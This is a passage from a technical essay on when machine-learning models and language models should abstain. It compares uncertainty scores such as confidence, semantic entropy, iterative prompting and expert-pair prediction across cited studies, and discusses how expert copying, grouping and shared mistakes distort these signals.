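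In a larger test, the model predicted which of 15,254 intensive-care patients with cardiogenic shock would die. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels to negative for training and used the original labels to measure errors. At 60% coverage, a related score called ambiguity reduced selective risk by 6.6% compared with confidence. Ambiguity measures how often the retrained models disagree with the corrected labels. Computing it therefore requires a label for each test patient, even one that may be wrong, which a system making predictions for new patients would not normally have.

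The confidence score in these tests was the predicted probability of the noisy label, so the condition for Chow's rule failed. Suppose a patient's true risk of death is 0.6. If a fifth of deaths carry the wrong label, a model that fits the noisy data perfectly will predict a risk of 0.48 (0.6 × 0.8). It will answer "survives" with a confidence of 0.52, although that answer is right only 40% of the time.

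But anyone who knows the noise rate can also divide the prediction by 0.8 to recover the correct probability. Disagreement benefited from the noise model in these comparisons, so a confidence score corrected in the same way would have been a fairer baseline. The results support using a second signal when the model's probabilities are wrong in a known way, but they do not show that paired expert answers would give a similar gain.

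### Better abstention or better answers?

A method can also appear better at abstaining because its answers are more accurate. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in language models trained to decline questions they would get wrong.

They begin with an example of how common measures mislead. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but the second gives far more correct answers. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%.

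Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at the same coverage and split the selective risk into parts. Let r₀ be the error rate of the starting model when it answers everything, and c the coverage. Then

selective risk = r₀/c − G_ans − G_dis × (1 − c)/c

G_ans measures how much the method improves the answers. It is the number of wrong answers the method corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis measures how well the method abstains, as the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

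Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and has to decline 30. Using a confidence threshold, it declines 24 that it would have got wrong and 6 that it would have got right, so G_dis is 80% and 16 of its 70 answers are wrong, or 23%. A trained model with the same G_dis also corrects 6 wrong answers and makes 2 right ones wrong, so 12 of its 70 answers are wrong, or 17%. The whole improvement comes from G_ans, which is 4/70.

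The experiments produced a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. The main abstention method, TruthRL, gives a model 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with thresholds applied to the starting model. The weakest threshold used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The strongest used semantic entropy, which is calculated by drawing ten more answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups.

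| Method | G_dis |
|---|---|
| TruthRL | 84.29% |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 84.64% |
| Threshold on log-probability | 59.47% |

These are averages over the nine combinations of model and question set. TruthRL seems to have learned a great deal about when to abstain when compared with log-probability, but it has no advantage in abstaining over semantic entropy, and its lower risk in that comparison comes from an average G_ans of 5.07%. The two thresholds differ by 25 percentage points, so the choice of baseline matters a lot. A new signal that beats only the log-probability of an answer may not beat a confidence score that accounts for meaning.

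The researchers then trained the same models only to answer correctly and used a separate score to decide when to abstain. The best version used a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. At matched coverage, its selective risk was on average 1.49 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Training for accuracy therefore did about as well as training to abstain, or slightly better. It sometimes made the model's own confidence less informative, but the improvement in answers usually outweighed this.

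The same confusion occurs in image classification. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) reports an error rate of 1.93% on the CIFAR-10 photographs at 90% coverage, compared with 2.89% for an ordinary classifier with a confidence threshold. Most of that difference existed before either model abstained. At full coverage, the error rates were 6.05% and 6.79%, so the new method made 74 fewer errors on the 10,000 test photographs. When both models abstained on 1,000 photographs, it made about 86 fewer. The new method may still have ranked its answers somewhat better, since abstaining removed 71% of its errors and 62% of the ordinary classifier's.

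### How to run a fair comparison

To find out whether V or C improves on confidence, a hospital should compute all three from the same pair predictor and use them to rank the same answers. Any difference in the results is then due to the ranking. The π experiment followed this design. Raghu and colleagues instead compared different networks, though their target was disagreement among doctors.

The hospital should compare the scores at the same coverage, ideally over the whole risk–coverage curve. For a fair comparison, it should first recalibrate the confidence probabilities if held-out labels show that they are miscalibrated. For free text, it should also include a confidence score that groups answers by meaning.

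The test also has to specify the kind of error before anyone sees the results, because each kind requires different test data. One label per scan is enough to measure mismatches with the next doctor. Measuring mismatches with the majority takes several labels per scan, and more if the doctors are closely divided. Answers that no expert would give are the hardest to identify. If 2% of doctors would give an answer, a panel of 50 will miss it 36% of the time, and the test will wrongly count it as a statistical hallucination.

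Even if pairs give a better abstention signal, they may not be worth collecting, because the same budget would pay for single labels on twice as many scans, and a model trained on more scans may answer more accurately. A fair test would train one model on each kind of dataset, use the best abstention score for each, and compare their selective risk at the same coverage.

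## Can language models use agreement signals without pairs of expert answers?

Two experts rarely answer the same prompt independently in the text that language models learn from. Developers who want an agreement signal have therefore looked for substitutes, such as showing a model its own earlier answers or comparing answers from several models. These methods avoid the expense of collecting more expert answers, but they provide no new evidence about what experts would say.

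### Putting a model's own answer in the prompt

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2024) proposes a method called iterative prompting. The model answers a question, its answer goes into the prompt, and the model answers again. If later answers depend heavily on earlier ones, that is a reason to abstain. This resembles the self-cheating test of Johnson and colleagues, but the model has not been trained on pairs.

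The method measures dependence by mutual information. Let Q(y₁, y₂) be the probability that the model answers y₁ and then y₂, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be the probabilities of each answer on its own. Then

I = sum over all pairs of Q(y₁, y₂) × log[Q(y₁, y₂) / (Q₁(y₁) × Q₂(y₂))]

If the two answers are independent, I is zero.

A short calculation shows what I can reveal. Suppose that two experts would answer independently, each with the true answer distribution p. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, then splits into three parts:

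divergence of Q from the experts' pairs = I + divergence of Q₁ from p + divergence of Q₂ from p

Divergences are never negative, so the divergence between the experts' pairs and the model's pairs is at least I. We can compute this lower bound without knowing p.

The bound has two weaknesses as a guide to abstention. A low value of I does not show that the model is accurate, and a high value may mean only that the model handles the repeated prompt badly. The four models in the table all start by giving each of two answers a probability of 50%.

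| Experts | What the model does with the first answer | I | Is the 50% correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | Ignores it | 0 | Yes |
| Evenly split | Copies it half the time, otherwise answers afresh | 0.13 | Yes |
| Unanimous | Ignores it | 0 | No |
| Unanimous | Always follows it | 0.69 | No |

Iterative prompting works if models behave as in the first and last rows. Pair training rewards this behaviour. A model without this training has learned from ordinary text how to treat an answer in its prompt, and in ordinary text a repeated statement may come from the same writer.

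Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, list iterative prompting among the methods that had done well on questions with one right answer. They object that it makes unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading context, citing research on prompts that contradict what a model has learned. They also tested it on questions with several right answers, which it was designed to handle.

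### Questions with known answer frequencies

The test needed questions with a known true answer distribution. Tomov and colleagues estimated one by counting how often each answer appears in Wikipedia alongside the question's key words. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found Elsa 188 times and Anna 91 times, so the estimated distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. They built two datasets this way, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553, and compared them with TriviaQA, where they treated each question as having one right answer.

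They defined epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. Each method's score is the probability that it puts two questions in the right order by this measure, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range of scores over six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The last row uses an ensemble of the three families.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
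|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the top answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Small network reading internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every method did much worse when questions had several answers. Iterative prompting always scored within 0.05 of semantic entropy for the same model and dataset, so the extra prompting gained almost nothing. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many methods did worse than chance at ranking.

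Tomov and colleagues prove that part of this failure is unavoidable. For any prediction over K answers, the epistemic uncertainty is zero if the prediction equals the true distribution. But the experts might all give the answer that the model considers least likely. The model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K. Any score computed only from the prediction is the same in both situations, as it was for the scans in cases A and B. When each question has one right answer, the prediction can equal the true distribution only if the model is certain, so a spread-out prediction always means missing knowledge.

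The proof does not cover iterative prompting, which uses more than the first prediction, so the only evidence against that method is the experiment. The experiment uses Wikipedia counts, not expert answers, and Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies with unlimited data. A model that always answered "Elsa" would also have a very large divergence from the true distribution without ever being wrong. The test therefore shows that these methods can't measure how well a model matches the spread of answers, which is a different task from catching false answers.

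Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether iterative prompting catches false answers. They used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 1 if a score ranks every wrong answer as more uncertain than every correct one and 0 if it does no better than chance. With the model Qwen3-14B, iterative prompting had a PRR of 0.014 on AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, compared with 0.483 for a simple confidence score. On TriviaQA, the PRRs were 0.204 and 0.738. The low TriviaQA result conflicts with that of Tomov and colleagues, perhaps because the target, model or implementation differed. Neither group found that the method helped on ambiguous questions.

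### Agreement among samples

A simpler substitute is to ask the same model many times without showing it its earlier answers. Unlike a panel of experts, the model draws all of these answers from its own predicted distribution. In case B, it would answer "cast" half the time for every scan, independently on each attempt, so the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 would be equally common, as in case A. A pair predictor trained on these pairs would learn to always estimate its epistemic uncertainty as zero.

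Drawing more samples therefore estimates the model's prediction more precisely, but gives no information about whether the prediction is right. A model that has learned a common misconception, for example, will repeat it in every sample. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most uncertainty methods for language models share this limitation, because they measure how consistent a model's answers are and so miss answers that are consistently wrong.

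In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) state the same limit for their method, which decides how many samples to draw and when to refuse. It tracks the gap between the shares of the most common and second most common answers. If the gap, minus a margin for sampling error, exceeds a threshold, the method keeps sampling until it sees a run of identical answers or reaches its budget, then gives the majority answer. If the gap is still unclear after a set number of samples, it usually refuses.

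For example, if seven of eight samples agree, the gap is 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75. The margin in their language-model experiments would be 0.47, and subtracting it leaves 0.28, just below the threshold of 0.3.

Liu and colleagues prove guarantees for a stricter version, but only for finding the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. This version also needs many samples before it can commit to an answer, about 2,000 if the top answer leads by 40 percentage points. The experiments on real questions used the looser version, which has no guarantee, with a limit of 16 samples.

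The model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the questions were 80 school-level problems from GSM8K and 80 harder ones from MATH.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a 16-sample majority on all questions | 88.8% | 73.8% |
| Coverage of BARS | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy of BARS on the questions it answered | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Refused questions | 15 | 40 |
| Refused questions that the majority would have got right | 10 | 26 |

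Refusing some questions raised accuracy. Across both sets, BARS avoided 19 errors this way, but it also refused 36 questions that a majority vote would have got right. It still gave 11 wrong answers, which sample agreement can't detect. The confidence intervals for accuracy with and without refusals overlap on both sets, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

### Agreement among models

Different models can correct some of each other's mistakes, because one may lack another's misconceptions. They can also share mistakes, particularly if they learned from similar text. In a test by Tomov and colleagues, disagreement among three models scored at least 0.85 on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA\*. If a question has three valid answers and each model prefers a different one, the models disagree as much as possible even though none of them is wrong.

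He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, use model disagreement for a more modest purpose, which is to choose where experts should spend their time. Two experts had written a codebook, a set of rules for labelling the strategies that tutors use in recorded sessions. Six language models applied an early version to 6,595 utterances. For each utterance, the researchers calculated

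disagreement = −(sum over labels of p × log₂ p) / log₂ 6

where p is the share of models that chose the label. The result is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels and 1 if each chooses a different label. The researchers used models from several companies because, in a preliminary test, agreement depended more on the underlying model than on the kind of expert it was told to imitate.

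The experts then gave feedback on the disputed cases in one of three ways, and a language model used it to revise the codebook. The feedback worked best when the experts labelled the cases and explained their reasons. The models' labels then matched the experts' consensus 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the codebook that the experts had revised over six months. When the experts instead answered written questions about the disputes, the labels matched at most 60.5% of the time.

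This use tolerates errors that would be serious for abstention. If the models disagree about an easy utterance, an expert wastes a minute on it. If they all make the same mistake, the codebook misses one improvement, whereas an abstention rule would give the mistake as a confident answer. All three kinds of feedback used cases found through disagreement, so comparing them does not show how much the choice of cases contributed.

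### Several right answers and unclear questions

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (April 2026) separated two situations that are often both called ambiguity. They took 539 questions and wrote three versions of each. One version had a single right answer, one asked for any item from a list of right answers (e.g. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one left out information needed to answer.

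They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. An answer to an underspecified question counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification, which the models almost never did. The table gives the average PRR, calculated here for rejecting up to 75% of answers.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified questions |
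|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Semantic density, which combines probability with similarity in meaning, performed best on questions with one answer but lost much of its advantage on other questions. Stated confidence worked much better for some models than for others. On questions with one answer, its PRR was 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B.

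When a question has several right answers, correct responses look uncertain. If a model knows four valid answers and considers them equally good, it gives each a probability of 1/4, the same as if it were guessing among four candidates, and its samples differ from one another in both cases. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because the valid answers have different meanings. The cheat-corrected confidence C of a calibrated pair predictor would be 1 when the model knows the four answers and 1/4 when it is guessing, just as it separated a known fact with 100 phrasings from an unknown fact.

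Underspecified questions cause the opposite error. The models tended to choose one interpretation and answer consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. An abstention rule would let many of these responses through.

Whether paired answers would fix this depends on what the experts see. Suppose a user asks "Who won the final?" in the middle of a conversation. If both experts read the conversation, they will name the same team. A model that receives only the question would learn to copy the first answer when predicting the second, so C would be low and the model would abstain. If the experts also see only the question, they may guess different finals. The model would learn that experts are split, and C would be high for each guess. It would be best if the experts asked which final the user means, because the model would learn to ask too.

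An earlier comparison in *MAQA* (2024), the dataset from which Goloburda and colleagues took their questions, found that uncertainty scores lost more of their accuracy on questions with several answers than on ambiguously worded ones. But that comparison did not count a failure to ask for clarification as an error. The 2026 tests included no reasoning models, and even GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so current systems may recognize unclear questions more often.

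### Adding a label for ambiguity

If ambiguity distorts uncertainty scores, a system could first estimate whether a question is ambiguous and then use that estimate to interpret the score. Staliūnaitė and colleagues built such a system in June 2026. One small network predicts errors on ambiguous questions, another predicts them on unambiguous ones, and the system weights the two predictions using an estimate of ambiguity. They tested five language models with six uncertainty scores, separately and together.

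The table shows the PRR for Qwen3-14B. "Annotated" means that the system received the dataset's own ambiguity label instead of a prediction.

| Dataset and score | No ambiguity information | Predicted ambiguity | Annotated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
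| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Predicted ambiguity improved every row, often by more than the annotated label did. That is surprising if the benefit comes from knowing which questions are ambiguous, since the predictions were far from perfect. The predictor ranked a randomly chosen ambiguous question above a randomly chosen unambiguous one about 73% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability contains more useful detail than a yes-or-no label.

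Another explanation is that the ambiguity predictor picks up direct signs of error. It appears to use more information about the model's response than any single uncertainty score captures. For iterative prompting on TriviaQA, the annotated ambiguity label did not help, but the predicted one nearly tripled the PRR, which is hard to explain by ambiguity alone. When the system already had all six uncertainty scores, annotated ambiguity added 0.020 on AmbigQA and 0.001 on TriviaQA. These small gains are a better estimate of the value of ambiguity information in this design. The reported figures for AmbigQA and TriviaQA may also be too high, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used for evaluation.

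A third dataset contains yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, and both answers count as correct if the question is labelled ambiguous. On 100 test questions, the annotated label raised the PRR with all six scores from 0.499 to 0.967. Most of this gain comes from the scoring rule, because the label identifies questions on which either answer will be marked correct.

### Where real pairs could come from

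Tomov and colleagues suggest training on joint distributions, the approach that Johnson and colleagues and Ahdritz and colleagues take. This requires finding or collecting pairs of answers.

Some datasets already contain more than one judgment of each item. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses two text collections, CEBaB and HateXplain, in which several annotators labelled each text, and calculates the true ambiguity from the spread of their labels. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed physician judgments, with at least two per case. Such data could train a model to grade or classify text, but it would not teach a model which answers two experts would write.

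Other projects produce pairs and may then discard them. He and colleagues describe one on Chinese policy documents in which three experts independently labelled about 500 paragraphs a week for three months, then discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. Each discussion produced a single consensus label, but the labels from before it are usable pairs. Saving both would require no extra labelling, though the project would also have to record which version of the rules applied each week. Without the version as an input, a model's estimate of its own ignorance would include the effect of rule changes.

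For free text, the most direct source of paired expert answers is demonstrations, the example answers that people write for fine-tuning. A developer could send some of the prompts to two writers who don't see each other's work. Many developers already have preference data, which also contains two responses to each prompt, but it is not a substitute. Someone judged one of the responses worse, so the two are not draws from the same expert distribution. Answers on a public forum may not be independent, because later writers can read the earlier ones and may avoid repeating them.

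Pairs of answers could also come from a larger model that a smaller model learns to imitate, but the smaller model would then be confident in the larger model's mistakes.

### What a decisive trial would measure

A simple first trial could use MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, whose answer frequencies are known, so a program can draw as many independent pairs as needed. For the Frozen question, it would draw Elsa twice 45% of the time, Anna twice 11% of the time and one of each 44% of the time. Researchers could fine-tune a language model on pairs for some of the questions and test it on the others, using the same ranking measure as Tomov and colleagues. Iterative prompting scored at most 0.60 on MAQA\*. A clearly higher score after pair training would show that iterative prompting scored low because the model lacked training, not because showing it an answer is a bad idea.

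The trial would need two controls. One model should train on the same number of answers, with one per question, to show whether any gain comes from extra fine-tuning. Another should train on pairs that repeat a single answer, which have the same format but don't show when experts differ. If this second control did as well as the model trained on pairs of independent answers, the gain would not depend on their independence.

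Success on simulated pairs would justify paying for real ones. The larger trial should use prompts like the triplets of Goloburda and colleagues, mixed together as they would be in use, with two people answering each training prompt. The main result would be the share of false answers at a fixed coverage, compared with the shares for semantic entropy and a confidence score. Researchers should also report coverage separately for questions with several right answers, because a method could lower its error rate by refusing to answer them. For unclear questions, they should count how often the model asks for clarification.

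The test would need many more than the 80 questions per dataset that Liu and colleagues used. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 7% takes about 1,350 answered questions per method at the usual 80% power, if the methods answer different questions. Giving every method the same questions would probably reduce that number.

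## When do the experts' answers mislead the method?

The theorems about pair prediction assume that the two answers to each question are independent draws from one distribution, and that the user wants the model to learn this distribution. If either assumption fails, a model can fit the training pairs perfectly and still report the wrong uncertainty.

### Experts who see each other's answers

Suppose doctors are evenly split on every scan in a group, and the model has learned this. If the second doctor works independently, both doctors order a cast for 25% of the scans, so V is 0 and C is 1. Now suppose the second doctor copies the first doctor's label 20% of the time. When the first doctor orders a cast, the chance that the second does too is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Both doctors then order a cast for 30% of the scans, so V is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 and C is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. At a tolerance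 of 5%, the model abstains on every scan in the group, although its prediction is exactly right.

In general, if the model knows the true probability q of an answer and the second expert copies at rate c, then

V = c × q(1 − q) and C = q / (q + c(1 − q))

The rarer the answer, the more damage copying does. To keep C at 0.95 or higher, the copying rate can be at most 5.3% for an answer with a probability of 0.5, 0.6% for one with a probability of 0.1, and 0.05% (about one pair in 1,900) for a sentence with a probability of 0.01. A few writers who paste in a colleague's answer could therefore ruin a free-text dataset. Deleting all identical pairs would not fix the problem, because independent experts sometimes give identical answers, and the method relies on how often they do.

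Copying is hard to detect from the pairs alone. With more training data, the model only predicts the copying more accurately. Held-out pairs collected in the same way contain the same copying, so the average product of their residuals would also be 0.05, and the model's variance would appear correct. Comparing how often the first and second doctors order casts doesn't help either, because the second doctors still order them for half of the scans.

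An expert who tends to contradict the first answer causes the opposite error, which is more dangerous. For example, V should be 0.16 for a group of scans that resembles the bag of 0.9 and 0.1 coins. If the second doctor deliberately gave the opposite of the first label one time in five, V would fall to about 0.08, and the model's predictions would seem more reliable than they are.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions*, state that experts answer on their own only if each expert's answer to a given case stays the same however many other experts also answer it. If this holds, the answers a second doctor gave after the first gave a certain label have the same distribution as the answers the second doctor would have given if asked. If the doctors confer, the two distributions can differ.

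The remedy is blinded labelling, in which neither expert sees the other's answer or discusses the case until both have answered. A hospital that already has unblinded pairs can check them against blinded pairs collected for randomly chosen scans. In the copying example, the doctors would agree on 60% of the unblinded scans and 50% of the blinded ones. With 400 scans of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so the hospital would probably notice the 10-point gap.

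### What both experts should share

Experts should not see each other's answers, but both should see the facts of the case. In the Frozen Lake game, both demonstrations in a pair came from the same round, so both experts avoided the same unsafe square. This gave the model evidence of a hazard that its inputs did not show.

Suppose Johnson and colleagues had instead paired routes from different rounds. The hazard is hidden, so the model's input is the same in every round. The first route would not help predict the second, so every route would have a C of 1, including a straight path across the lake.

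We can describe the hidden square either as part of the input that the model fails to use or as part of the random variation in the experts' routes. Johnson and colleagues point out that the choice makes no difference to a model trained on single routes, because the training data and the loss are the same either way. It does matter with pairs, because whatever both experts know counts as part of the input, like the patient's notes in an earlier example.

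The same mistake could easily happen with medical records. A hospital with one label per patient might pair the labels of two patients who have the same age, symptoms and test results. If those records are the model's only input, the two labels are independent given that input, so a calibrated model would report a V of zero for every patient, however much the records leave out.

### Which experts make up a pair

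The choice of experts can also change the result. Suppose doctors are split evenly between two schools. For a certain kind of fracture, doctors from one school always order a cast and those from the other never do. The model can identify the fracture but has no information about which school's doctor will treat the patient. The table shows what the model learns from three ways of choosing the doctors.

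| Second doctor | Pairs that agree | V | C for "cast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random from all doctors | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Always from the same school as the first | 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always from the other school | 0% | −0.25 | Undefined, since p₂ is 0 |

The difference between the schools counts as ambiguity when the doctors are chosen at random, and as the model's ignorance when both come from the same school. A hospital that wants to know what doctors in general would say should choose both at random. One that wants to follow the practice of the patient's own clinic should pair doctors from that clinic. It could then give the model the clinic's name as an input, which would remove the ignorance and bring V back to zero.

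The third row is never appropriate, because the two answers are not independent. A milder version occurs whenever a small, fixed pool of doctors labels every scan and each pair consists of two different doctors. If the target is the average opinion of a pool of n doctors, V comes out too low by

(variance of the doctors' individual probabilities of "cast" for a scan) / (n − 1)

averaged over the scans. With three doctors, the error can be as large as 0.11. With 50 doctors, it is at most about 0.005.

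Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for groups of similar annotators in CIFAR-10H, which Johnson and colleagues also used. They removed the photographs on which everyone agreed and the annotators with few labels. This left 1,560 photographs with 20,426 labels from 114 annotators, whom they call experts although they were crowd workers.

Their test of similarity compares how strongly two annotators lean towards each answer. Suppose one annotator calls a photograph a cat, and on such photographs a second annotator favours "cat" over "dog" at least as strongly as the first does. If the two are similar, the second should not call this photograph a dog. Even one violation of this rule put two annotators in different groups. The researchers found 352 violations and divided the annotators into fifteen groups, seven of which had only one member.

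They then used one annotator's label to predict another's on new photographs. The table shows how often three methods were right.

| Method | Annotators in the same group | Annotators in different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first label | 51.3% | 45.1% |
| Uses the first label but not the groups | 66.0% | 55.2% |
| Uses the first label and the groups | 79.9% | 45.1% |

The third method assumes that the first label is uninformative about annotators in other groups, so its accuracy across groups equals that of the first method. The second method's results show that this assumption is wrong, since the first label improved predictions by about 10 percentage points across groups and almost 15 within groups.

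These results do not show that the annotators' labels depend on each other once the photograph is fixed. The methods received only 20 numbers summarizing each photograph, so the first label also helped by providing information about what the photograph showed. Pair prediction is supposed to measure ignorance of this kind. But the benefit of having the first label depended on who gave the second, so a pair predictor trained only on pairs from within a group could produce a different V from one trained on random pairs. The groups may reflect skill as well as different standards, because careful annotators tend to choose the correct label and therefore agree with one another.

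### Finding groups from anonymous records

A hospital can compare pairs within and across groups only if it records who gave each label. An anonymous number for each annotator may be enough. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, used such numbers to group annotators in 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech, covering 18 languages.

The researchers measured agreement between each pair of annotators on the texts both had labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. They then grouped annotators with similar patterns of agreement, usually into three clusters. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, for example, eleven annotators formed clusters of three, three and five. In many of the other datasets, the same three people had labelled every text, so each was treated as a separate cluster.

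On the 15 datasets where clustering was possible, Belay and colleagues trained one model per cluster and combined the predictions by majority vote. This method beat a model trained on majority labels in 11 datasets and a combination of one model per annotator in 11. The scores all measured agreement with the majority label, so they do not show whether the clusters capture real differences of opinion. Two annotators who copied from each other would also agree unusually often and might end up in the same cluster.

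The datasets show two other reasons to keep these records. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, one annotator labelled 46.3% of the texts and another only 3.9%. With three labels per text, a randomly chosen pair would include the busiest annotator about 31% of the time, so a pair predictor would give that annotator's opinions far more weight than those of most others. High agreement can also mislead. In the English hate-speech data, all annotators agreed on 75% of the posts, but kappa was only 0.28. About nine in ten posts were not hateful, so much of the agreement came from easy cases.

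### Psychiatrists with different standards

Groups of experts can still differ even when the experts have similar training and written instructions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 language models' responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then independently scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential for harm.

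The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which here estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum, and was 0.269 over all the ratings. The rest of the variation came from differences between the psychiatrists and other inconsistency in their ratings.

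The lowest value was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response explained the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that rater A gave a 4. In interviews, rater C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A accepted any response that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

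Jafari and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. For boundaries it was −0.203, with a confidence interval from −0.244 to −0.160. If two ratings of the same response were independent draws from one distribution, they would at worst differ as much as ratings of different responses, so alpha would fall below zero only by chance. The negative value comes from comparing different people with fixed, conflicting standards, much like pairing doctors from opposite schools.

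These ratings would therefore make poor training pairs. If rater A always came first and rater C second, the two answers would come from different distributions. Shuffling the order would give both answers the same distribution, but they would still be dependent. A developer would need to use many more psychiatrists or train the model to predict the ratings of a particular psychiatrist or school.

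Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical approach before they start, so that each rating is labeled with the approach behind it. They have not tested this, since they learned about the three psychiatrists' approaches only in interviews afterwards. Their study also has too few raters to show how common each approach is. None of the psychiatrists rated a response twice, so the study cannot separate lasting differences between them from one person's inconsistency.

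Even with perfectly chosen pairs, C would not be a sufficient safeguard here. If the model learns exactly how psychiatrists divide over a response, V is zero and C is 1 for each of their ratings, so the model does not abstain. But the psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. Their ratings differed from their average by 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues suggest sending the most disputed cases to a human, which requires predicting the disagreement rate in addition to using C.

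### Mistakes that every expert makes

Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. If every doctor overlooks a certain hairline fracture, a model that has learned to make the same mistake will answer "no cast" with a C of 1, because the method measures only the model's distance from the experts.

Under Johnson and colleagues' definition, the correct answer, "cast", would be a statistical hallucination, because no expert would give it and its true probability is therefore zero. The wrong answer that all the experts give would not be one. Collecting more labels per scan would not help, because it would only measure the experts' shared mistake more precisely.

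The method misses only mistakes that the model has learned to predict. If an incorrect note in a patient's chart misleads both doctors and the model has only the scan, the first doctor's mistake helps to predict the second's, which raises V and triggers a warning.

Expert opinion can be far from the truth, as it is for suicide risk. Jafari and colleagues cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Matthew Large and others, which found that clinicians' judgments of this risk were only slightly better than chance. A model could imitate those judgments perfectly, with a C of 1 throughout, and still be almost useless for finding the patients at risk.

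The remedy is to check some of the model's answers against a better standard, such as a later CT scan or a panel that reviews all the evidence. Hospitals usually reserve these checks for cases on which doctors disagree, so they miss mistakes that all the doctors make. The hospital should therefore check a random sample of the answers that the model was confident enough to give. If it checks 300 answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If it checks only 60 and finds none, it can be equally confident that the rate is below 5%.

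Adjudication is less useful when the experts disagree about what counts as a good answer. Jafari and colleagues argue that a discussion between their psychiatrists would have required someone to give up a defensible clinical view. The result might then reflect conformity within the group. For example, a panel may be unable to settle how often an AI system should remind users that it is not a professional, even though it can establish whether a bone is broken.

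### New patients and new practices

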